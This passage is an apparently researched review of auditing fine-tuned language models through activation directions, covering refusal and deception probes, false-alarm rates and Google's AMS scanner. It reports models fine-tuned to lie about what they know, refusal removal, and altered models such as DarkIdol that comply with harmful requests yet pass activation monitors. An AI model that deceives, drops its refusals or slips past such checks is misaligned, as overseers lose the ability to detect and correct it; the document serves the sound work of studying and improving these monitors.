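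Those figures may be too high, because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the layer. They also noticed that shorter prompts got larger scores even when the request was the same. And the test compared projections with the request in the prompt, while an auditor needs to know how the model will behave. Still, the test is more relevant than steering, and it gives a reason to trust a toxicity reading more than a hallucination reading.

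A model may not show two traits strongly even if its profile has large projections on both. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of general traits. In 40 pairs, both traits came out more than 20 points weaker than when each was steered alone. This supports Nghiem and colleagues' advice to treat their seven numbers as joint coordinates.

### Refusal directions

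Refusal once seemed the simplest trait to measure. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction, computed as a difference of means, mediates refusal in language models. If that held for every fine-tune, an auditor could use one number to tell whether a customer's model had become more willing to answer harmful requests.

The usual contrast, however, compares prompts the model refuses with prompts it answers, and nearly all the refused ones are harmful. The resulting direction could therefore represent the model's recognition that a request is harmful, its tendency to decline, or a mixture of both. In 2025 Jiachen Zhao and colleagues concluded that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. An auditor needs to distinguish the two, because a fine-tune may still recognise a dangerous request and answer it anyway. Activations along a direction that mostly tracks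 recognition would look normal in that model.

Models can also refuse at different stages. When Zeng and colleagues added the borrowed evil vector to gpt-oss-20b, the model still refused some requests partway through its written reasoning, when it wrote that it was heading towards harmful content and changed course. A check that reads activations at the last token before the model starts writing would be too early to detect this. If a fine-tune removed only that later safeguard, the projection might not change.

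Some developers deliberately make refusal depend less on one direction. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) describes two such defences from 2025, one of which uses fine-tuning to distribute the refusal signal. Both protect a model's refusals against interference with the original direction, which remains in the model. An auditor who measured only that direction could miss much of what makes the model refuse.

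### Deception directions

Deception requires an intention to mislead, so a model can say something false without deceiving anyone. It may be mistaken, or a user may have asked it to play a flat-earther. Researchers who build a deception direction therefore need a proxy for the intention to mislead. They usually train a linear probe, a direction fitted to labelled examples so that its dot product with an activation separates honest replies from dishonest ones.

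In one of the best-known attempts, published in 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they tested the probes in situations where the model deceived without being instructed to, such as insider trading. One version of their training data paired the same true scientific facts with an honest instruction and a dishonest one, so only the instruction differed.

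A probe trained this way may learn to recognise the instruction. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers. But every lie came from a prompt that set up a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. The paper points out that the probe may have learned the difference between the prompts.

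von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes for problems like this. They had models answer factual questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, including a medieval physician and a conspiracy theorist, and compared the replies with the same models' ordinary answers. Most of the probes did well. Then the researchers placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt, so the prompt no longer gave the answer away.

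In a separate test, they used questions where the correct answer broke an instruction. For example, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then offered the correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for some of the probes.

| What the probe was trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
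|---|---|---|---|
| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, including questions where the instruction demands a wrong answer (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

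It is debatable whether the replies in the middle column are deceptive. A model playing a flat-earther at a user's request is not trying to fool that user, so a probe for intent to deceive arguably should not flag the reply. Von Klinski and colleagues count such replies as lies because they contradict what the default assistant says and could still misinform a reader. The last column shows a clearer problem, because all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance there, which suggests that they partly detect disobedience. Customers often fine-tune a model to follow their format more closely, and an auditor using such a direction could mistake that for a change in honesty.

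Their own probe did much better, though they designed its training data to remove the same confusions they tested for. It also stayed above 0.900 with the characters on the two Gemma models they tried. They expect that other confusions remain.

A probe that works on one kind of lie may also miss another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four but failed on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the types together did well, so the failure came from the choice of training examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) instead targets separate kinds of deception and provides training prompts for 16 of them, from white lies to forgery.

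Deception directions have so far performed poorly on fine-tunes designed to lie. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) built directions by having models play deceptive and honest characters. One test model, a fine-tune of Llama 3.3 70B, knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. The honest answers in that dataset are also denials, so the wording does little to distinguish them from lies. Every character-based direction from the base model was near chance, and one scored 0.436. Rebuilding the directions inside the fine-tune raised the best score to 0.641, but an auditor with a fixed set of directions would be using the base-model versions.

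The same directions looked much better elsewhere, but Al Zami and colleagues show why that can mislead. In one dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. A direction built partly from characters who feign ignorance flagged 88% of the lies there, nearly all of which were denials, but also 95% of the honest denials. When the lie and the honest reply were both the sentence "I do not know the answer," the three main character-based directions scored about 0.71 to 0.72 on Llama. They also scored 1,000 random directions on the same replies, and the best few per cent reached 0.733 or more.

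A direction built from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same denial, worked better. It scored 0.793 on the identical sentences. It scored 0.861 when rebuilt inside the gender fine-tune, slightly above 0.824, the top of the range for random directions. But it scored only 0.440 on a Mistral model fine-tuned in the same way.

All of these tests score individual replies. An audit based on activation shifts needs evidence that a fine-tune trained to deceive moves along the direction on neutral prompts and that honest fine-tunes don't. Nghiem and colleagues come closest. They used their honesty direction to screen whole fine-tunes, but it helped predict emergent misalignment rather than lying. A provider could reasonably include the direction in a profile alongside other useful measures, but should not treat a normal honesty score as evidence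 that a model doesn't deceive.

### A good detector may steer badly

Steering tests offer limited reassurance because the direction that best changes a trait may not be the one that best detects it. Suppose activations have two entries, and true statements score 1 higher than false ones on both, on average. Within each group, the first entry has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference of means is (1, 1). Scoring statements along it gives an AUROC of only about 0.76 because the first entry is so noisy, while using the second entry alone gives almost 1. But steering the model along the second entry alone reproduces only half of the average difference between true and false statements.

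Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this trade-off in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, for truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment. They computed a range of directions from the formula

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance of activations within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the plain difference of means, and a smaller λ puts more weight on the entries that vary little. The researchers compared the directions at steering strengths chosen so that each disturbed unrelated text equally.

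In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe was not the best steering direction. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. For truthfulness, however, the best probes steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference of means, while for sentiment they steered about as well. Directions closer to the difference of means tended to steer better, and this held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* also reports that how well deception can be detected does not always match how well it can be controlled.

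The monitor described earlier uses differences of means and chooses its layers by steering, so it may be optimised for steering rather than measurement. This probably hurts measurement less than the scores of 0.60 and 0.89 suggest, because those scores come from comparing different texts. An auditor compares the two models on the same prompts, so much of the variation between texts cancels. The variation that matters is among harmless fine-tunes along the direction, and adjusting for it would require a collection of them.

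Sadeghi and Becker's results also show why steering needs a random control, since some behaviour apparently changes under almost any disturbance. When they steered models towards saying "I don't know", wrong answers that the models had been unsure of turned into abstentions 18 to 44 percentage points more often. Steering along random directions produced an increase of 1 to 9 points at the same level of disturbance, and a larger one when the steering was stronger.

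Probes still worked well when the researchers transferred them between models using a linear map fitted on neutral text. They kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance performance. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.97, keeping 85% would mean a score of 0.90. Transferred steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect, less than the probe in 11 of 12 cases. These transfers were between models from different companies. A fine-tune is much closer to its base model and needs no map, so one would expect a probe to transfer at least as well, but the gender fine-tune is a reason not to assume this.

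### Different directions, same behaviour

Even a perfect steering result would not identify a unique direction. Suppose again that activations have two entries, and that the rest of the model uses only the first. Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises the first entry by 1. Adding (1, 3) does the same, and the extra 3 has no effect on the output. The two vectors steer identically, so no experiment on the model's output could show which one represents the trait.

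The directions (1, 0) and (1, 3) can give very different measurements of the same shift. If a fine-tune shifts activations by (0, 2), the output doesn't change. The projection onto (1, 0) is correctly 0, but the projection onto (1, 3), after dividing by that vector's length of √10, is 6/√10, or about 1.9. An auditor using (1, 3) would see a large change in a trait that had not changed. If the shift is instead (−3, 1), the projection onto (1, 0) is −3, but the projection onto (1, 3) is (−3 + 3)/√10, which is 0. The auditor would then pass a model whose behaviour had changed a great deal.

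*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves that steering vectors are non-identifiable, meaning that many different vectors fit the same observations, whenever some directions have no effect on the later layers. The proof treats those layers as linear, which is a fair approximation for small changes to the activations. In a real model, these directions would more often have a very small effect than none.

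Their experiments are less convincing than the proof. They added a random vector of length 1, at right angles to the steering vector, and found little change in steering for five traits in two models. But most random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions will do little, and if the steering vector is much longer than 1, the addition is relatively tiny. They also compared the difference of means with a vector from principal component analysis. For sentiment in Llama, the two had a cosine similarity of −0.54, so they pointed in partly opposite directions, yet their effects barely differed. It is hard to see how both could make text more positive, so perhaps neither changed it much.

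For a given set of prompts, the difference of means gives a single vector, but the proof rules out using steering to show that it is the right one. The three evil vectors in OLMo-3 show the same problem in practice, since they are far apart but all effective. An auditor could build each direction in several ways and check whether the versions agree about a given fine-tune. It would be better still to test the projections on fine-tunes whose behaviour is already known, as Nghiem and colleagues did. Their monitor needs the projections to predict misalignment, which they can do even if their trait labels are slightly wrong.

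### When fine-tuning changes what a direction means

All of this concerns directions in the model they were extracted from. An auditor applies them to a fine-tuned version of that model, and the fine-tuning may have changed what the directions do.

Persona vectors extracted early in pretraining can often still steer the finished model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors at points throughout OLMo-3's pretraining and added them to the finished chat model. Even very early vectors steered it, although their cosine similarity with vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. In a second model, Apertus-8B, most early vectors also worked, but the "evil" ones had almost no effect on the chat version unless they came from late in pretraining.

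Other evidence suggests that training can change how a model represents traits relative to one another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that post-training moved the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of untruth, so probes transferred between them less well. A customer's fine-tune is usually much smaller than a developer's post-training, so it should disturb the directions less.

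Glass and colleagues report the most worrying result for an auditor. They used a known refusal direction to edit the weights of five models, which cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the models on a general instruction dataset in which only about 0.1% of the examples were refusals. The refusal rate rose to 61%, even though training reversed less than 1% of the edit in every run. Across 20 runs, which included a different kind of training and a second behaviour, the amount of behaviour that returned did not correlate significantly with the amount of the original weight pattern that returned.

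The models now seem to refuse through a different mechanism. Glass and colleagues suspect that the original direction no longer controls refusal in them, but they did not test this. If they are right, an auditor projecting onto that direction could conclude that a model still rarely refuses when it has gone back to refusing most harmful requests. The opposite error, in which a model stops refusing but its projection doesn't change, would be more dangerous. The study doesn't show that this happens, and its models were unusual because somebody had already altered them.

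An auditor could check for drift by rebuilding each direction in the fine-tuned model and comparing it with the original. Nghiem and colleagues' recipe would require 300 readings per trait, or 2,100 for seven traits, on top of the 115 for the profile. The model would not have to write any answers, so this might be practical for the most important fine-tunes. A large angle between the old and new directions would be a reason to distrust the projection, whatever its value. A small angle would be weaker evidence in the projection's favour, because the behaviour could come to depend on something else while the direction stayed the same.

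## How often harmless fine-tunes raise the alarm

A direction that measures its trait imperfectly can still be useful for screening if harmless fine-tunes rarely cross the threshold. In the main test by Nghiem and colleagues, all five of the monitor's false alarms came from runs that crossed the 6% misalignment line later in training, so they were early warnings. The monitor flagged none of the 12 runs that stayed safe throughout.

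Twelve runs without a false alarm are weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. A monitor that wrongly flagged 22% of harmless fine-tunes would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 12. These 12 runs were also an easy test, because training on number sequences barely moved the models' activations.

Maths training moved them further, and on Llama and Gemma only the size of the shift distinguished it from training on bad medical advice. On Mistral and Qwen, harmless training also followed the dominant axis less closely. Size can be misleading, though. Two Llama runs moved equally far but had very different misalignment rates, so an alarm based on distance would have to flag both or neither.

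### Careful and reckless answers to the same prompts

A fairer test of false alarms compares harmless and harmful training on the same subject. Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of first-person stories that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each prompt. They then fine-tuned each of the four models separately on the reckless and the safety-conscious stories, using the same 1,000 prompts for both. They ran each fine-tune with three random seeds, for a total of 24 runs.

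The table shows the finished models. The second column gives the length of the seven-number trait profile as a multiple of the base model's average activation length.

| Model and training | Length of profile | Predicted misalignment | Measured misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, careful | 0.41 | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama, reckless | 0.57 | 16.3% | 22.2% |
| Mistral, careful | 0.08 | 4.3% | 0.0% |
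| Mistral, reckless | 0.23 | 14.7% | 26.4% |
| Qwen, careful | 0.18 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen, reckless | 0.28 | 6.4% | 7.4% |
| Gemma, careful | 0.12 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma, reckless | 0.39 | 16.3% | 21.7% |

Careful training moved Llama further than reckless training moved any of the other three models, so a single limit on shift length would not work for all four. The full profile did much better. Llama's careful runs moved 72% as far as its reckless ones, but their predicted misalignment was only 21% as high, and none of the 12 careful runs was above the 6% line. Within each model, though, shift length alone would also have separated the careful runs from the reckless ones, so the two Llama runs that moved equally far are better evidence for using the whole profile. The careful stories may have differed from the reckless ones in length or style, and Rao and colleagues found that answer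 length can affect misalignment.

The random forest flagged 2 of the 216 safe checkpoints in this experiment. Ridge regression flagged 53, including all 45 of Mistral's. Its AUROC on Mistral was 1.000, but its predictions for the safe Mistral checkpoints were all above 6%.

Across both experiments, the random forest flagged none of 24 harmless fine-tunes at the end of training. The true false positive rate could still be as high as about 12%, or higher if runs on the same data tend to give the same result.

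### When harmless data makes a model less safe

In these counts, a fine-tune is harmless if it rarely gives malicious answers to innocent questions. Some of the same models might be harmful by another standard. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), fewer than 100 training steps on standard instruction data sharply reduced refusals in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

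Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, studied 138 fine-tunes of eight chat models, made using five harmless datasets. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. When asked for help robbing a bank, Llama 3.1 8B gave a plan after training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, but still refused after the same amount of training on maths problems instead.

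The kind of data mattered most. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 low-rank fine-tunes of the seven main models. Maths and medical exam questions mostly did not, though maths weakened it by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Changing only the random seed changed the result by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A provider therefore can't reliably predict from the dataset alone whether a particular model will lose its refusals.

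Nghiem and colleagues also used Alpaca, as a harmless control for long training runs. An alarm based only on distance along the dominant axis flagged about 69% of those checkpoints. They count these as false alarms because the misalignment rate stayed below 6%, but they measured that rate on open-ended questions, not harmful requests. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, training on Alpaca raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with harmful requests from 0.7% to at least 34%. The training settings differed, so this doesn't prove that the flagged models had also become less likely to refuse harmful requests, but some of the alarms may have been correct warnings of that change.

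Estimates of how much safety models lose to harmless fine-tuning vary widely. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could raise the success rate of harmful requests from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Low-rank adapters reduced the early damage but protected less as the data grew. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, describe the effect of ordinary harmless data in their setting as comparatively modest. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers train and test the models. Fraser and colleagues found surprisingly large differences in measured safety after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup.

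Harmless data can also change a model's character. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity tasks. After standard training on 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, the models endorsed more statements associated with narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Two training methods that limit what the model learns, one of them by penalising departures from the original model, produced no significant change.

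In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), fine-tuning on advice written by people moved a model 2.4 standard deviations along an "impolite" direction, 2.1 along "apathetic" and 1.5 along "evil". There is some support for interpreting the first shift as impoliteness, because that direction separated contemptuous replies from others with an AUROC of 0.98. But the paper warns that such results do not validate every trait interpretation. An auditor who took the "evil" score literally might reject a model that had only learned people's bluntness.

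### What the refusal direction shows

Cao and colleagues also tested whether a loss of refusals shows up along the original model's refusal direction. They measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests lay along this direction at the last token before the answer. Models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of 43% of the original separation, compared with 88% for the others. A flag based on this measurement could therefore correctly identify weakened refusals even if the customer uploaded nothing harmful.

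But the right threshold depends on the model. On a closely related probe, five Gemma fine-tunes that had barely weakened kept only 42% to 50% of the separation, while fine-tunes of Qwen3-32B that had clearly weakened kept 57% to 76%. A 55% cutoff would flag the five Gemma models and pass the Qwen ones.

Some of the change at that token is unrelated to safety. A probe for request length also lost separation there, falling to 72% in models that had kept their refusals. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the refusal direction itself also drifts during ordinary instruction tuning, most in the first pass through the data. When Cao and colleagues fitted a new probe inside each weakened model, it kept 67% of the separation, while the original model's probe kept 38%. An auditor who uses only the old probe would overestimate the loss.

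This measurement also needs harmful requests. Activations on harmless requests hardly moved along the probe's direction, so a check that uses only neutral prompts would probably miss this loss of refusals.

### When the behavioural test is wrong

An alarm can also look false because the behavioural test missed something. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice containing different shares of subtly harmful examples. Internal readings taken with the seven-trait code moved steadily as the harmful share grew. But when the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

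A provider that tested this model only with reasoning on would have recorded the internal warnings as false alarms. If customers can turn reasoning off, it makes sense to test both settings before dismissing a warning.

The provider's response should depend on what it finds. A clinic whose chatbot has lost its refusals needs a safer model, but the flag isn't evidence that the clinic meant harm. The model may be easy to repair, since Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples can restore refusals.

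### How many flags would be correct

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when harmful fine-tunes are rare. If a share π of fine-tunes is harmful, and the check flags a share d of the harmful ones and a share f of the harmless ones, the proportion of flags that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

In the main test by Nghiem and colleagues, 46% of the checkpoints were dangerous, and 213 of the monitor's 218 flags were correct. A provider with mostly honest customers would see a much smaller share of dangerous fine-tunes. The table applies the test's error rates to 10,000 fine-tunes, with 1.8% of dangerous ones missed and 2.0% of harmless ones flagged.

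| Share that is harmful | Harmful models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 4,517 | 108 | 98% |
| 10% | 982 | 180 | 85% |
| 1% | 98 | 198 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 5% |

If 1% of fine-tunes are harmful, two of every three flagged customers have done nothing wrong. That error rate may be acceptable if a flag leads to a fuller audit, but not if it blocks the model automatically.

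The 33% figure is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the monitor's false positive rate runs from 0.4% to 4.4%, so 71% of flags would be correct at the low end and 18% at the high end. Gradient boosting wrongly flagged 11.6% of safe checkpoints, and at that rate only about 8% of flags would be correct.

If 1% of fine-tunes are harmful, the false positive rate would have to be about 1% for half the flags to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a provider would need to test about 300 harmless fine-tunes without a false alarm, and the published experiments include only 24. If 0.1% are harmful, the rate would have to be about 0.1%, and the provider would need to test about 3,000.

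The share of flags that are correct also depends on what counts as harm. If weakened refusals count, 61% of the fine-tunes that Cao and colleagues made from harmless data were harmful. Customers' data will differ from those five datasets, but the true share of harmful fine-tunes could be far above 1%. More of the flags might then be correct, if the check responds to weakened refusals.

The published error rates are per checkpoint, but a provider has to accept or reject whole fine-tunes. A provider that tested 13 checkpoints from each run and rejected the model after any flag would reject 23% of harmless fine-tunes (1 − 0.98¹³) if each checkpoint had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so the real figure should be lower.

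### Testing many traits

The same arithmetic applies when an auditor tests each trait separately. With one test, 2% of harmless fine-tunes raise a false alarm. With seven independent tests at 2% each, 13% raise at least one. With 50, the figure is 64%:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

Fifty traits is not an extreme number to test, given that Zeng and colleagues tried to steer 53. Overlap between trait directions makes the tests less independent, which would usually lower the chance that a harmless fine-tune raises at least one alarm. If all 50 tests always agreed, that chance would stay at 2%, the rate for a single test.

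An auditor can control the total false-alarm rate by raising the threshold for each test. To keep the total at or below 2% with 50 tests, the auditor can let each test flag at most 0.04% of harmless fine-tunes. But then a harmful model needs a much larger shift to raise the alarm, and the auditor would need thousands of harmless examples to set the threshold accurately.

Averaging all the traits into one score avoids multiple tests but can hide a real change. In behavioural tests, Kaplan found that harmful advice mainly affected self-interest and compliance with harmful requests, and that a single overall score would have missed the shift. The seven-trait monitor is a compromise between separate tests and an average. It learns to combine the trait scores into one prediction, but this requires examples of dangerous fine-tunes as well as harmless ones.

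### Setting the threshold on harmless fine-tunes

An auditor without examples of dangerous fine-tunes can score a collection of harmless ones and set the alarm threshold at the 98th percentile of their scores. Future harmless fine-tunes should then raise false alarms about 2% of the time, as long as they resemble the collection.

Suppose the harmless scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The threshold would be about 0.18. If customers then switch to a higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, every score might rise by 0.05. In that case, 21% of harmless fine-tunes would score above the threshold. If the harmful scores rise by the same amount, the AUROC will not change, so it will not reveal the problem.

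*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that higher learning rates made a small OLMo model's internal features drift further, even when its training loss was similar. The provider might therefore be unable to tell from its usual training records that the threshold no longer fits.

Longer training can make a threshold even less reliable. On the long Alpaca runs, Nghiem and colleagues tried a classifier that used the seven traits and the number of training steps. It flagged 95% of the checkpoints for Llama, 47% for Qwen, 33% for Gemma and none for Mistral. Their preferred alarm for long runs, which left out the seven traits, flagged none for three models and 2.8% for Gemma. That alarm sounded when the estimated probability of danger passed 50%, but it worked only within a narrow range of thresholds. A 30% threshold would have flagged 73% of Qwen's harmless checkpoints,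 and a 60% threshold would have missed 26% of Llama's dangerous ones.

Updating the base model can also raise false alarms. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes that flag harmful prompts, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless ones. They kept the probes and thresholds fixed while replacing the models with updated public versions. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In those 10 comparisons, the AUROC changed by at most 0.0058. Resetting the thresholds using stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target.

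That repair needs only prompts, but to recalibrate a check on whole fine-tunes, the provider needs a collection of models, each of which takes a training run. Past customers' models could help if the provider kept them and they used the same base model and settings.

The collection of harmless fine-tunes also has to resemble what customers submit. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a jailbreak detector with a threshold set for 5% false alarms on curated harmless prompts flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Calibrating on the same number of prompts from real users gave fewer false alarms, so the kind of prompt mattered. A collection of fine-tunes on textbook maths and Alpaca could similarly misrepresent the fine-tunes that insurance firms and clinics submit.

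The harmless fine-tunes used to calibrate the alarm should include some that make a model more cautious. Zhong and Raghunathan measured the length of the activation shift in models whose safety training contained poisoned examples. The safety training and the poisoning both produced large shifts, and a threshold set at the 98th percentile for ordinary prompts could not separate them. A provider that had never calibrated on safety training might therefore flag a customer for improving a model's refusals.

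Comparing a suspect model with a harmless fine-tune on the same subject would remove some of these differences. For this reason, Kaplan uses a model trained on correct advice as the reference. Kaplan also compares two samples of answers from the same model to see how large a difference chance alone can produce. A similar test for activations would be to train two models on the same harmless data with different random seeds. If a customer's fine-tune differs from the reference no more than these two models differ from each other, there is little reason to flag it.

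The provider must still decide which fine-tunes belong in the harmless collection. If it includes every model trained on harmless data, many of them may have stopped refusing harmful requests, and the threshold would treat that as normal. If it includes only models that pass a safety test, the audit will flag more customers whose data is harmless, but more of those flags will identify models that need repair.

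## Harmful fine-tunes that the check misses

Internal checks can also pass harmful models. Google's Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS), an open-source tool for checking public models, passed two models that answered nearly every harmful request in a later test. Messenger (2026) explains how the scanner works and examines both cases in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*.

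### Google's AMS scanner

AMS checks whether a model's activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. It uses pairs of similar prompts, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. There are 16 pairs for each of three concepts: harmful content, attempts to override the model's instructions, and requests the model should refuse. For each concept, the scanner goes through these steps:

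1. Run the 32 prompts through the model and record the activation at the last token.
2. Build a direction from the harmful and harmless averages, in the same way as a trait direction.
3. Project each prompt's activation onto the direction, and average the projections within each group.
4. Divide the gap between the two averages by the typical spread within a group:

separation = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / σ

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average projections of the harmful and harmless prompts, and σ is their pooled standard deviation. If the harmful prompts average 9, the harmless ones average 3 and σ is 1.5, the separation is 4. The scanner tries layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the model and keeps the one with the largest separation. The lowest separation among the three concepts decides the result. A model passes above 3.5, gets a warning between 2 and 3.5, and counts as critical below 2.

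This first tier needs only the suspect model. A second tier compares the suspect model with a trusted copy of the model it is supposed to be. The two models' directions must have a cosine similarity above 0.8, and their separations must differ by less than 20%. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre GPU because the model doesn't have to generate answers.

A trait profile projects the activation shift onto fixed directions, but AMS builds a new direction inside each model it scans. A large separation therefore shows that some direction distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but not that the model refuses the harmful ones.

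### From the announcement to the paper

Google's April 2026 announcement, *Introducing AMS*, reported a clear difference between intact and altered models. Safety-trained models scored 3.8 to 8.4, and "uncensored" versions scored 1.1 to 1.3. A Llama model with its refusals removed scored 3.3, and one never given safety training scored 0.69.

The announcement left out an exception Google already knew about. *AMS* (2026), a preprint from 17 days earlier, noted that DarkIdol, a model labelled uncensored, had "unexpectedly passed". Either the label was wrong or the model had changed in a way the scanner couldn't detect.

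Messenger's later paper tested this by giving 14 models 20 harmful requests each and looking for refusal phrases at the start of the replies. DarkIdol complied with 19 of the 20. Its compliance rate was 97% rather than 95%, presumably because the remaining reply counted as partial compliance.

To test the thresholds, Messenger set them using 13 models, classified the fourteenth, and repeated this for every model. The scanner classified 10 of the 14 (71%) correctly. In two of the four errors, the label was arguably wrong. Mistral 7B was labeled safety-trained, but it scored 1.39 and complied with 95% of the harmful requests. The scanner also rated an altered Llama critical when it was labeled only as a warning, and that model complied with 93%. The other two errors were DarkIdol and an altered version of Gemma 2 9B that complied with every harmful request.

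It is fairer to group the models by behaviour. Eight complied with at least 75% of the harmful requests, and the scanner passed two of these at its usual threshold of 3.5. It also passed all six models that complied less often. With so few models, the miss rate of one in four is a very rough estimate, and it may be too low because Google chose the threshold using models from this set.

Across the 14 models, separation correlated with compliance at −0.546, so it accounted for about 30% of the variation in compliance. The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.423, and not statistically significant.

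The scores are also imprecise. Messenger estimated how much each score would change with a different sample of prompt pairs, and the 95% intervals had a median width of 3.4, more than twice the distance between the critical and pass thresholds. Single scores also tend to be too high, because the scanner measures separation on the same prompts it used to find the direction that best separates them. The top of the range in the announcement was Llama 3.2 3B's score of about 8.4, which is above that model's entire interval of 3.64 to 7.95.

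Messenger recommends using the lower end of the interval instead. With the same pass threshold, this would flag both DarkIdol and the altered Gemma. But it would also flag four safety-trained models that had passed, including the original Gemma.

### Four classes of altered model

Messenger sorts altered models into four classes according to what happened to their activations. The table gives one example of each.

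| Change in activations | Example | Separation | Similarity to trusted direction | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation collapsed | Dolphin 2.9 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 95% |
| Separation fell and direction turned | Altered Llama 3.1 8B | 3.33 | 0.55 | 93% |
| Direction turned but separation remained | Altered Gemma 2 9B | 4.54 | 0.83 | 100% |
| Separation and direction both remained | DarkIdol | 5.45 | No figure given | 97% |

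The first tier flags the Dolphin and Llama models. Messenger credits the second tier with catching the altered Gemma, but that model should have passed under the paper's rule because its similarity was above 0.8 and its separation had changed by only about 15%. The similarity did fall to 0.70 at some layers, so a stricter rule might flag it. The tool's documentation, PyPI's *AMS* page, gives a looser cutoff of 0.7.

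Other models with their refusals removed might pass the second tier too. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared the direction for harmful intent in four small safety-trained models with the same direction in versions that no longer refused. The angles were 11°, 21°, 26° and 42°, so three of the four would meet the cosine similarity requirement of 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37°. Llorente-Saguer computed the directions from the whole prompt, so AMS, which uses the last token, might measure different angles.

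DarkIdol is the hardest case. Its separation stayed between 4.01 and 5.45 at every layer from 20% to 90% of the way through the model, so choosing another layer would not have exposed it. The safety-trained Llama it was fine-tuned from had a separation of 5.67 and complied with 57% of the same requests. DarkIdol's compliance was 40 percentage points higher, but its separation barely changed.

Messenger calls this class undetectable from activations alone, at least with measurements like those AMS makes in a model's middle layers. The evidence comes from one model, and the paper describes DarkIdol's direction as preserved without reporting a similarity figure.

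Messenger therefore recommends a behavioural test for every model that passes the screen, so screening saves much less work than it is supposed to. Running the 20 harmful requests took only two or three minutes per model, and DarkIdol would have failed even that short test.

### Recognising harm without refusing

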